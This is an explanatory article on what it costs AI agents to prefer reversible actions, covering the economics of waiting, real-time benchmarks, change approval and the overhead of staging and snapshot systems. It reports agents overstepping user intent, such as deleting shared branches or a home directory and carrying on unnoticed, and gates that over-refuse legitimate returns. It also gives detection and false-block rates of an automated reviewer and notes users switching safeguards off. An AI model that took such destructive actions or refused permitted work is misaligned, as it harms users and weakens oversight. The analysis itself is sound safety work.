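# What It Costs When AI Agents Prefer Reversible Actions

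## What a preference for reversible actions is, and what it can cost

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or fill in forms. It works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Some steps are easier to undo than others, and developers can build an agent to favour those it can undo, even when a more direct step would finish the job sooner. A reversibility-preferring policy is a rule by which an agent accepts some cost to keep its effects undoable. The costs include extra computing, delays and more work for the people who supervise the agent. These costs also affect safety, because people may turn off a safeguard they find too burdensome.

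*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The example is adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents. A branch is a named line of work in Git, a widely used program for keeping the history of code. Old branches pile up, some on the programmer's own machine and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local ones.

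A more cautious agent could handle the request in several ways. It could substitute an action that it can undo, such as putting "archive/" in front of each old branch's name, which leaves the work in place. According to Git's manual, renaming a branch keeps its settings and its log of past positions, whereas deleting a branch also deletes that log. The agent could also stage the change. Staging means holding an agent's changes in a separate place until someone or something accepts them. Here, the agent would write the deletions into a list and run nothing. The moment when staged changes take effect in the real system is the commit. (Git uses the same word for something else, a saved version of the code.) The agent could also wait for information. Git can list the branches whose work the current branch already contains, which are safe to delete, and the agent might wait a week to see whether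 a colleague adds anything to the others. Or it could ask the user with a confirmation request, which is a prompt that stops the agent until a person allows or refuses an action.

Each of these has a drawback. Renamed branches still clutter the list, someone has to read the staged deletions, waiting a week leaves the job unfinished until then, and asking a question interrupts whoever has to answer it.

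### Four classes of action

An action is reversible if a known later action can fully undo its effects. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate a computer screen, gives the example of ticking a checkbox in an unsubmitted form. A compensable action has no exact undo, but a later action can partly make up for its effects at a cost, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays a fee. An irreversible action has lasting effects that no later action can undo or make up for. For example, the owner of a leaked password can change it, but a leaked credential "cannot be unread", as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) put it in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of how coding agents damage people's files.

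*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adds a fourth class for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other three are actions with an exact inverse, actions that can be compensated for at a cost, and actions with no remedy. An action *a* has an exact inverse only if performing *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as it was, or in symbols exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id. Creating a file passes this test because deleting the file undoes it. Buying a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee does not, so it counts as compensable. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data has no remedy.

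The scheme gives a way to price a change of mind. Suppose the user revises the request halfway through the task. Zhai and colleagues define the adaptation cost as

adaptation cost = cost of compensating actions + cost of abandoned work.

An earlier action that conflicts with the new request needs no undoing if it had no effect, and is usually easy to undo if it has an exact inverse. If it is compensable, someone must compensate for it. If it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the revised request. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the tools and not in the planner, since no planner can unsend an email. This conclusion is more a restatement of the definitions than a discovery, and it holds only after the agent has acted. Before that, a planner can leave the email until last. Zhai and colleagues recommend scheduling irreversible steps late, which is a way of preferring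 reversible actions.

### Why reversibility is a matter of degree

Authors who agree on the classes still sort the same action differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classes the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Both positions are defensible, because a correction can repair the recipient's plans but can't make the recipient forget what the email said.

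Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An agent could meet the first condition with a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state that a later rollback can restore. In the branch example, the branch's name and the identifier of the saved version it points to are enough to recreate it. But the agent still needs permission to write to the shared server, and a colleague may already have noticed that the branch was missing and rebuilt it from an older copy.

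Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on timing and on the services used with Git. Once nothing refers to a piece of saved work, Git's routine clean-up keeps it for a grace period, two weeks by default, and then discards it. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes a button that restores the branch behind a closed pull request (a proposal to merge work into the main code). The same deletion can be permanent on another server.

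Even a working undo can do damage. In small controlled tests, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file and then restored the whole file from a snapshot. When nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, this recovered the original in all four test files. When another person had meanwhile edited a different paragraph, the rollback erased that person's work in all four. Recovery can also depend on the browser and the type of editor. Reopening a closed tab brought back an unsaved plain-text draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and an unsaved rich-text draft was lost in all three.

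A label attached to a tool's name is therefore provisional. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, marking 62 percent as no-effect and 21.5 percent as irreversible. When one of them reviewed a selection with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more severe.

Some designers replace classes with a score. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) rates each action from 0 (no way back) to 1 (exact recovery). A compensable step scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *w* is confidence in the rating and *l* is the share lost, for instance to a cancellation fee. A sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate refuses anything under 0.80. With *w* at 0.95, a booking with a loss of 0.1 would score 0.855 and be allowed, while one with a loss of 0.2 would score 0.76 and be refused. People set these numbers by hand,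 and their choices can determine whether an action is allowed. In a set of logged decisions on airline tasks, every decision had at least one candidate that scored 0.50 or more, but only 36.6 percent had one that reached 0.80.

### Why an agent would pay for it

Keeping a choice open has value in itself, which economists call option value, because agents forecast the consequences of their actions badly. An agent that could foresee every consequence would simply take the best action at once. Anthropic lists misjudging how far an effect reaches as one cause of dangerous actions, as when an agent mistakes a shared branch for its own. Of the 290 public reports of file damage, leaks and security flaws that Zhong and colleagues collected, 130 involved a model taking an action that did not match the user's intent. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory,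 because "~" is command-line shorthand for that directory. Users also can't count on the agent to notice in time. In 68 percent of the reports that record the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had happened. The damage could not be fully undone in 40 percent of the cases where recoverability was known. These figures describe failures and do not measure how often agents fail, because people write reports when something has gone wrong.

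### What caution costs

The most direct drawback of preferring reversible actions is computing overhead. Snapshots take time and storage, and using a second model to check each action takes more processing. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer handles most approvals, but Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip it so that routine coding is not delayed.

Delay can last much longer than the work that causes it. A user may need only twenty seconds to answer a confirmation request, but if the user is at lunch, the agent waits an hour. Anthropic argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic is making the case for a product that removes most of those reviews, but the mechanism is plausible. Delay can also lose an opportunity that later work can't recover, such as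 when a cheap fare sells out or a deadline passes.

Confirmation requests also take up human attention. As requests accumulate, people pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of confirmation requests. Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests carefully or approved them by habit.

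A reviewer, human or automated, can let a dangerous action through or refuse a harmless one, which is called a false block. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer refuses. The fast first filter in Anthropic's automated reviewer refused 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own employees. A slower second check cut false blocks to 0.4 percent, but in a set of just 52 dangerous actions, the share that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent, leaving a final detection rate of 83 percent.

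The effect of a false block depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's design, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another route, so the block adds only one retry. Kang and colleagues' gate replaces the agent's action with a fixed refusal. They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three domains, and average task success rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the retail domain, the gate often refused returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gains came mostly from weaker models on airline tasks, where a version of the gate that refused nearly every change did about as well as the full one. Refusing a weak agent's actions may therefore have helped there whether or not they were reversible. The benchmark did not measure how much harm the refusals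 prevented.

The last cost arises when users respond to the others by switching safeguards off. They can add an allow-rule, a standing instruction that lets a class of actions run without confirmation, or turn on bypass mode, in which the agent never asks for confirmation. The Claude Code option for this is "dangerously-skip-permissions". According to Zhong and colleagues, frequent prompts push users either to approve everything blindly or to turn on such a mode. An over-cautious policy can therefore protect less than a milder one that users would have left on.

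### How to count a cost

The overhead of a cautious policy can only be measured against a named alternative, either acting at once or asking about everything. It is the difference between the two policies, minus the rework that caution avoids. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and asks about 3 of them, at twenty seconds per question. The questions take one minute more attention than acting at once, but over half an hour less than asking about everything.

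Rework changes the answer again. Let *c* be the cost of asking, *p* the chance that the action is harmful, *d* the detection rate and *L* the cost of repair. Let *f* be the share of harmless actions that the user wrongly refuses, and *b* the cost of each such refusal. Asking pays for itself when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *b*.

Suppose a harmful action takes one hour to repair (an invented figure), a question takes twenty seconds, and the user never errs. Asking then saves time overall if more than about 1 action in 180 is harmful. If the user catches only half the harmful actions and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the harmless ones, losing ten minutes each time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 70. Irreparable harm can't be counted in *L* as rework, so it needs a separate entry beside the net cost.

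Whether undoing part of the work is more efficient than starting again also depends on what is measured. Zhai and colleagues ran simulated tasks in which the user changed the request midway. Undoing only the work from the first conflict onward discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, at about the same quality. But it used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 136,800 compared with 116,600.

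Much of the evidence on real use comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests, but this does not establish how much manual approval slows work overall. Businesses that adopt auto mode may differ from other users, and the figure does not account for the work of fixing bad pull requests.

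| Kind of evidence | Costs it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Delay and lost opportunities | Results depend on assumed odds and prices |
| System measurements | Computing overhead | Leave out the people who review the changes |
| Controlled experiments | Human attention, false blocks | Stakes are often artificial |
| Usage records | Frequency of requests, use of allow-rules and bypass mode | An approval does not show that anyone read the request |
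| Agent benchmarks | False blocks (as failed tasks), computing overhead | Users and tools are usually simulated |
| Incident reports | Rework and lasting harm that caution might have avoided | No count of the runs that went well |
| Interviews | Reasons for switching safeguards off | Small samples, sometimes chosen by the seller |

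## The price of waiting: option value, refundable choices and missed deadlines

An agent that has not yet acted has nothing to undo, so waiting is the simplest way to keep its options open. Economists have studied when waiting is worthwhile since the 1970s. Their models define the trade-off exactly but require probabilities and prices that an agent rarely knows. Most data on what agents lose by being slow come from simulated tasks.

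### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could either preserve or develop. Development would be permanent, and nobody knew how much people would value the land in its natural state. Preserving the land for now would let the planner learn more about that value before deciding whether to develop. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year under the name "irreversibility effect". Both results imply that the loss of future options should count against an irreversible choice. The OECD, in a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, describes the size of this loss as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying the commitment.

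Even a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome should apply the charge, because she can decide better once she has the information. But the argument applies only to actions that nobody can undo. According to *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, uncertainty would not affect when investors should invest if they could freely reverse a project. By the same reasoning, an agent gains nothing by hesitating over an edit it can fully undo.

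The argument also assumes that information will arrive during the wait, and agents often can't count on that. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher's planner learns as time passes, whatever she does with the land. An agent may instead learn by acting, in which case a reversible step can be worth more than waiting. For example, the agent learns little about the old branches on the shared server by waiting a week if no colleague happens to touch them. If it renamed a branch, anyone who depends on it would soon complain, and the agent could then change the name back.

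Economists are most confident in the irreversibility effect for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to delete a file. It can fail when the decision-maker also chooses how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but breaks down when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. That exception matters little for an agent deciding whether to run a command.

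### What an investor loses by waiting

Preserving the land also means going without the income from development in the meantime. Work on real options treats the chance to invest like a financial option and weighs this loss against the value of waiting. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) modelled a firm that can choose when to start an irreversible project while the project's benefits and cost both move randomly. In their simulations, with parameter values they considered reasonable, the firm did best to wait until benefits were twice the cost, rather than follow the familiar rule of investing as soon as benefits exceed costs.

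Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) gives a simpler version in which the cost *I* is fixed. The firm should invest once the project's value reaches

*V*\* = *I* · β / (β − 1),

where β is the root greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (*r* − δ)β − *r* = 0.

Here *r* is the interest rate and σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year. The cost of waiting is δ, the yearly return that the firm forgoes by not having invested, as a share of the project's value. With *r* and δ at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ doubles to 40 percent, the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. If σ stays at 20 percent and δ rises to 20 percent, the threshold falls to about 1.12 times the cost. So a firm that forgoes a fifth of the project's value in each year of delay should invest soon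 after the project's value exceeds its cost, even though the investment is just as irreversible.

Some firms seem to wait in this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to expand capacity, and found that it explained both the size and the timing of the investments well. But mining firms can use the long public record of copper prices to estimate how much their prospects fluctuate. An agent asked to book a flight or tidy a server has no such record and must guess.

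### A ticket with invented prices

A small example shows how much depends on those guesses. A traveller asks an agent to book a trip. A non-refundable ticket costs $300 and a fully refundable one costs $360. Let *c* be the probability that the trip falls through. The non-refundable ticket costs $300 whatever happens. With the refundable one, the traveller gets the money back if the trip falls through, so the expected cost is 360(1 − *c*). The refundable ticket is cheaper when

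360(1 − *c*) < 300, or *c* > 1/6.

An agent that always buys the refundable ticket therefore overpays for people whose plans are firm, by an average of $42 a ticket at *c* = 0.05 and $6 at *c* = 0.15.

Now let the agent wait until it knows whether the trip is on. It then buys a non-refundable ticket or nothing, but in the meantime the fare rises to $450 with probability *q*. The expected cost of waiting is (1 − *c*)(300 + 150*q*), which is less than $300 when

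*q* < 2*c* / (1 − *c*).

At *c* = 0.15, waiting beats the non-refundable ticket only if *q* is below about 0.35. Waiting saves the traveller $45 on average by avoiding a 15 percent chance of paying $300 for nothing. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, this $45 is a cost of buying now. Waiting also carries an expected loss of $127.50 × *q*, since the higher fare matters only if the trip goes ahead.

| Chance that the trip falls through | Non-refundable now | Refundable now | Wait, 20% chance of a fare rise | Wait, 50% chance of a fare rise |
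|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 | $342 | $314 | $356 |
| 15% | $300 | $306 | $281 | $319 |
| 30% | $300 | $252 | $231 | $263 |

No policy is best in every row. The agent should buy the cheap ticket at once if the traveler's plans are firm. If the plans are doubtful, it should wait when the fare is fairly stable and pay for a refundable ticket when the fare is likely to rise.

The agent might also wait and learn nothing. Suppose the traveller's plans settle in time only with probability *k*, and otherwise the agent has to buy a non-refundable ticket without knowing those plans. Waiting is then worthwhile only if *q* < 2*kc* / (1 − *kc*). If *k* is one half and *c* is still 0.15, the chance of a fare rise must be below about 16 percent. If *k* is zero, waiting is never worthwhile.

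Some sellers will hold a price for a fee, which amounts to selling the option directly. At *c* = 0.15, a hold that lasts until the traveller's plans settle is worth up to $45 compared with buying the non-refundable ticket now, and up to $25.50 compared with waiting without a hold when there is a 20 percent chance of a fare rise. The fees sellers charge for holds and refunds would give reversibility a market price, but none of the studies cited in this section reports them.

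### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Waiting costs the traveller at most $150 if the fare rises, but the loss can be much larger if the seat sells out, and the agent can't undo it later. Suppose the trip is worth $1,000 to the traveller, the fare stays at $300 and *c* is 0.15. Waiting still saves $45 on average, but if the seat has gone and the trip is still on, the traveller loses a net benefit of $700. If the seat sells out with probability *s*, the expected loss is 0.85 × $700 × *s*, or $595 × *s*, which exceeds the saving once *s* passes about 7.6 percent. For a trip worth $2,000, the threshold is about 3.1 percent.

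Put generally, waiting pays only if

value of what the agent will learn > expected rise in price + (chance of losing the opportunity × what it was worth).

However careful it looks, waiting fails when little will be learned or the opportunity won't last. Environmental economists met the same problem, because restraint can also cause permanent losses. The OECD gives the example of a fishing fleet whose owners can't readily convert their boats to other uses. A rule that protects the fish may therefore leave the boats without a use, and losing the fish or the use of the boats can be irreversible.

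Waiting and preferring reversible actions are therefore different policies for an agent. The refundable ticket secures the seat and keeps the money recoverable, and at *c* = 0.15 it costs $6 more on average than the non-refundable ticket. An agent that delays the purchase protects the money but risks losing the seat. Asking for confirmation carries the same risk until someone replies. The agent could set a time limit and say what it will do if nobody replies, but if that default action is irreversible, the time limit removes the protection that the question was meant to give.

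### What agents lose when the clock keeps running

Ordinary training doesn't show how much an agent loses by being slow. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), the environment in conventional reasoning training stands still while the model thinks. In several recent benchmarks the environment keeps changing during that time, and the results are the best available measurements of the loss.

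*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 web tasks and 20 games in which a late action can fail. In one web task, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 percent of the tasks when the environment was frozen during their reasoning, but 14 and 24 percent, respectively, when a real clock was running. Slow servers could explain part of that gap, so Tang and colleagues also used a simulated clock that advanced one second for every 64 tokens a model wrote. The two models then completed 30 and 34 percent, so much of the loss remained even when server speed no longer mattered.

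More reasoning did not reliably help. With higher reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 42 to 58 percent when the environment was frozen, but fell from 16 to 8 percent under the real clock. In one game of Gomoku, a board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but it kept checking the coordinates and ran out of time, taking 12.5 seconds.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, found a similar reversal with a separate set of 180 game tasks, 60 of which they used for final testing. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, beat a fast decision model called Jev in five of six games. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 on a 100-point scale of progress, while Jev, which responded in about half a second, averaged 13.51. Pan and colleagues then had the slower model study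 Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it, and two rounds of this raised Jev's average to 24.19. An agent can apparently keep some of the benefit of slow thinking by doing it before time is limited. The equivalent for a cautious agent would be to agree with the user in advance on what it may do when time is short.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to office work than games do, testing agents on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and a shopping app. In one task, the agent must message the colleagues it is due to meet to ask who will order the cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. When the simulation did not count the time that models took to generate responses, success on such timed tasks rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and from zero to 34.4 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Both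 models date from 2025. As GPT-5's reasoning effort went from minimal to high, its score on tasks that required a long series of changes rose from 31.9 to 69.2 percent, while its score on timed tasks fell from 5.2 percent to zero. *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, calls this an "inverse scaling law", but it draws on the same benchmark and so is not separate confirmation.

Waiting can do harm when the environment keeps changing. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents on three games that kept running while the agents decided what to do. In two of the games, if the agent had not decided in time, the player kept moving in the same direction, sometimes into a wall. Agents that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when they had 32,000 tokens for each step of the game, but only 0.05 when they had 4,000. Speed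 alone is a poor remedy, because a quick agent can make mistakes that a little thought would have prevented. Agents that always answered quickly scored 0.89 on the easiest games and 0.15 on the hardest. Agents that ran both kinds of reasoning in parallel fell only to 0.58 under time pressure and to 0.50 as the games got harder.

These studies all measure delay from a model's own thinking, not from caution about irreversible actions. The two delays can be equally long. GPT-6.1-sol's 19 seconds is close to the twenty seconds a user might need to answer a confirmation request, and either would have lost the game of Gomoku. But a slow model is slow at every step, while an agent that asks only before risky actions pauses occasionally. The benchmark designers also chose tasks because timing matters in them, so the drop from 70 to 14 percent does not show how often ordinary errands have deadlines.

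Tang and colleagues come closest to counting failures caused by excessive caution. They had an AI judge sort 2,326 failed attempts by main cause, and it attributed 19 percent to thinking for too long. It attributed another 13 percent to wrong decisions about whether to act or wait, but this category includes agents that acted too soon as well as agents that hesitated. None of the studies cited here measures the opportunities that agents lose through caution. An experiment could do so by running the same model in real time with and without confirmation requests, using simulated users who take realistic times to reply.

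Many deployed agents do not need to respond quickly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey of practitioners with case-study interviews, reports that 66 percent of deployed agents may take minutes or longer to respond, and that 17 percent have no set limit. Only 5 of 20 cases required real-time responses, including agents that talk to people by voice. Some interviewees said that agents taking minutes were still ten times faster than the staff who previously did the work. For such agents, a twenty-second pause loses few opportunities. However, the sample probably overstates how common this tolerance for delay is, because organisations are less likely to deploy an agent where its slowness would make it useless. An hour's wait for an absent user would also be much longer than most of the delays reported here.

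### Change approval in human organisations

Many software companies have long used a slower form of confirmation request, in which an outside committee, usually called a change advisory board, or a senior manager must approve significant changes before they reach customers. This is meant to prevent failures, but it causes delays. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people who work with software, mostly engineers and managers, covered both. DORA is a research programme at Google Cloud, which sells services for building and releasing software.

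DORA sorted respondents' organisations into four groups by how often they released changes, how long a change took to reach customers, how often changes failed and how fast service recovered afterwards. The slowest group took between one and six months to release a finished change, compared with less than a day in the fastest. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the slowest group. DORA found no evidence that these organisations had fewer failed changes. Its data also supported the explanation that slow approval could make matters worse by leading teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which do more damage if something goes wrong.

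The 2.6 figure needs careful interpretation because DORA defined the groups partly by speed, so a process that delays releases will move an organisation towards the slowest group almost by definition. The failure rates are better evidence on whether approval improves safety, but they too are self-reported and correlational. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after releases have gone wrong. If troubled organisations are the ones that adopt strict approval, the comparison could hide a real benefit. DORA also found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested heavy controls as one reason among several.

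The survey therefore gives reason to doubt that approval by distant reviewers makes software safer, though it doesn't show that such approval never does. It is weaker evidence about confirmation requests, which go to the person who set the task and may take seconds to answer. A closer parallel is a review queue for agent-written code, where changes may wait for days. DORA's finding about batches would apply there too, because a person who opens a queue of forty staged changes has more to check at once and more to undo if a mistake gets through.

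The harm from delay is most visible during an outage, when customers stay without service while a repair waits. There is little direct evidence. The book *Accelerate* reports that organisations that required outside approval for changes took longer to restore service, and their changes failed about as often as those of other organisations. This is again a correlation, and recovery may have been slow for reasons other than waiting for permission.

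Suppose an outage costs $200 a minute and the engineer on call needs five minutes to approve an agent's proposed repair, so asking costs $1,000. A wrong repair would cause a further $20,000 of damage, but the engineer would always recognise one. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong repair is above 5 percent. If the agent can reverse the repair in a minute for about $200, asking costs more than even a certain mistake, so the agent should try the repair at once.

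DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends peer review within the team, supported by automated tests, and warns against putting every change through the same process. It also advises making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. Teams with a slow process may need a separate route for urgent changes, with checks that have to work when people are most rushed.

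## Measured overhead of staging, snapshots and rollback

An agent that stages its changes can keep working before anyone approves them, which avoids much of the waiting described above. But the computer has to keep a second version of the affected files, record what changed and apply the changes at the commit. Several research teams measured this extra work in 2026, each comparing its own system with alternatives it had set up itself. They found the overhead small for files and programs on the agent's own machine. Emails, payments and other effects on outside systems are harder to stage.

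### How a staged file system works

After their study of file damage, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. Every command the agent runs reaches the computer's files through YoloFS, including scripts whose names don't indicate what they do.

Suppose an agent has to update a settings file, delete an old log and rename a folder. When the agent opens the settings file to change it, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and directs the edits to the copy. An index in memory links the file's usual name to the copy. YoloFS marks the log's name as absent in the index and leaves the log itself alone. It points the folder's new name at the old location and copies nothing. If the agent then lists its files, YoloFS combines the index with the original file system, so the agent sees the new settings, no log and the folder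 under its new name, even though the user's real files have not changed.

YoloFS also writes each change to a journal. When the agent finishes, a companion program replays the journal and shows the user the net result, meaning the files added, modified, deleted or renamed. Only the user, not the agent, can commit the changes, abort them or leave them staged for later. Committing puts the staged files in place and carries out the deletions and renamings. Aborting empties the store and the journal.

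By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command, so the agent can undo one command without losing the rest. The snapshot is only a marker in the journal. If the agent later changes a file it staged before the marker, YoloFS writes a new copy and keeps the earlier one. To roll back to a snapshot, the companion program replays the parts of the journal that led up to the marker and loads the resulting index.

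### Why older designs slow down

Union file systems such as Linux's OverlayFS place a writable layer over a read-only one. A single writable layer holds the combined effect of all the agent's commands but not the state after each. To keep those states, the system must freeze the layer after each command and put a new one on top. It then has to search down through the stack to find a file, which takes longer as snapshots accumulate. Renaming can also be slow, because OverlayFS copies a file's whole contents to the top layer before moving it. YoloFS keeps one index for the current state and leaves the history in the journal, so old snapshots don't slow the search.

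Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with OverlayFS and BranchFS, a research file system for agents, on a 16-core server, with the common Linux file system ext4 as the baseline. They added steps to OverlayFS to imitate YoloFS's functions. As snapshots accumulated, creating new files and reading untouched ones became slower on OverlayFS and BranchFS but not on YoloFS. OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers grew too long for Linux to accept.

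The most realistic test followed a real series of changes to the Linux kernel. The workload made a working copy of the code and built the kernel. For each change, it searched and read the relevant files, edited them, rebuilt the kernel and saved the result in Git. At the end, it committed everything to the ordinary file system. YoloFS matched ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files, or less than 35 microseconds a file. OverlayFS was 18 percent slower than YoloFS, partly because it had to set up its stack of layers again for each snapshot. BranchFS added over two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds, and a bug then stopped it from continuing the test.

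The raw speed tests slightly understate YoloFS's overhead because they used a one-gigabyte file that was already in the staging store. YoloFS read and wrote that file within 2 percent of ext4's speed, while OverlayFS was 12 to 23 percent slower on writes and on reads from memory. The first time an agent opens a large file for editing, however, YoloFS has to copy all of it, even if the agent changes only one word.

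### Saving running programs as well as files

Restoring files is not enough if a program is still running with the discarded contents in its memory. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves files, running programs and changes to an outside database together. The system records only the memory and file blocks that have changed since the last snapshot, instead of saving everything again as a full snapshot does.

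Guo and colleagues compared Planarian with full snapshots by recording a coding agent's actions and replaying the same recordings on each system, so that random differences in the model's answers could not affect the result. They took a snapshot after every tool call and rolled back once at the end. On nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Planarian added 1 percent to the completion time and full snapshots added 20 percent. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added under 3 percent and full snapshots added 59 percent. The full snapshots also used a simpler file system, so these gaps reflect Planarian's better storage as well as its smaller snapshots.

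Small snapshots work well because an agent usually changes little at a time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the coding tasks it analysed, an average step changed 12.2 percent of the agent's memory and about 0.005 percent of its files. The DeltaBox system freezes the current file layer and makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process. The two processes share memory until one changes it, so the duplicate requires little copying. The system can also switch OverlayFS layers while programs are running, without the repeated set-up that slowed OverlayFS in the kernel test.

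Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives on the same kind of work. Two of these, E2B and CubeSandbox, save the state of the entire virtual machine, a simulated computer in which the agent runs.

| Method | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Saved process and copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Incremental snapshots of a Firecracker virtual machine | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
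| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copied files, with earlier commands repeated | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |

The setup in the last row saved no running programs. Each time the agent went back, it had to restart, reload its data and repeat its earlier actions, which took over 14 seconds. Even slow snapshots can therefore save time if the agent often has to undo actions.

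Part of DeltaBox's speed comes from saving less. Unlike a snapshot of the whole machine, it leaves out the virtual machine's operating system and files outside the task's code folder. The workload also favours fast rollback, because the agent searched for solutions by trying several approaches and returning to earlier points, with an average of 26 saves and 28 restores per run. Over whole runs, DeltaBox added 1 to 2 percent to the time spent on model responses and actions, compared with 64 to 86 percent for E2B and 74 to 104 percent for CubeSandbox. A cautious agent would go back much less often. But saving accounted for 71 percent of E2B's overhead and 55 percent of CubeSandbox's, so an agent that took as many snapshots and never restored them would still have incurred most of the overhead on those two systems.

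### When the model's thinking time hides a snapshot

While a model works out its next action, the agent's machine often has nothing to do. The system can take a snapshot during this time. If the snapshot takes *s* seconds and the model takes *m* seconds to respond, the agent loses only

added delay = max(0, *s* − *m*).

If a one-second snapshot runs while the model is working, it adds no delay when the model takes five seconds, but adds 0.7 seconds when the model takes 0.3 seconds. The same snapshot system can therefore show more overhead with a faster model.

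In a search test by Guo and colleagues with two model calls at each step, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's, but the whole run took only 9 percent longer because most of the snapshot time overlapped with the calls. On their building and configuration tasks, full snapshots and rollbacks took about 24 times as long as Planarian's, too long to fully overlap with the model's responses, and the overhead reached 59 percent.

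The delay from saving a snapshot also depends on the agent's design. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so E2B and CubeSandbox paused the agent for 0.7 to 1.3 seconds on average each time they saved the machine. DeltaBox keeps the connection to the model in a separate process, so the model's response can arrive while DeltaBox is saving the agent, and the measured delay was zero.

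Snapshots are harder to hide when an agent sends several commands without consulting the model in between. This was one reason Planarian added 3 percent on 50 database tasks. A rollback can't overlap with the next step, because that step depends on the restored state. The final commit also adds a delay if the user is waiting for the files. Hiding a snapshot doesn't reduce the processing it requires, so on a server with many agents the work could slow down the others.

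Better performance offsets some of this overhead. Guo and colleagues let an agent playing a Mario game return to earlier snapshots after it failed, and within 100 steps it scored 15 times as much as an agent without snapshots. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the scores were 1.4 times as high. Rollback explains only part of the gain, since an agent that took snapshots but could not return to them also outscored the agent without any. That may be because the pauses changed the timing of the games.

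### Effects that the agent can only hold back

Snapshots of the agent's machine don't cover outside services. For an action on one of those services, the system can record a compensating action, hold the original action until the commit, or refuse it.

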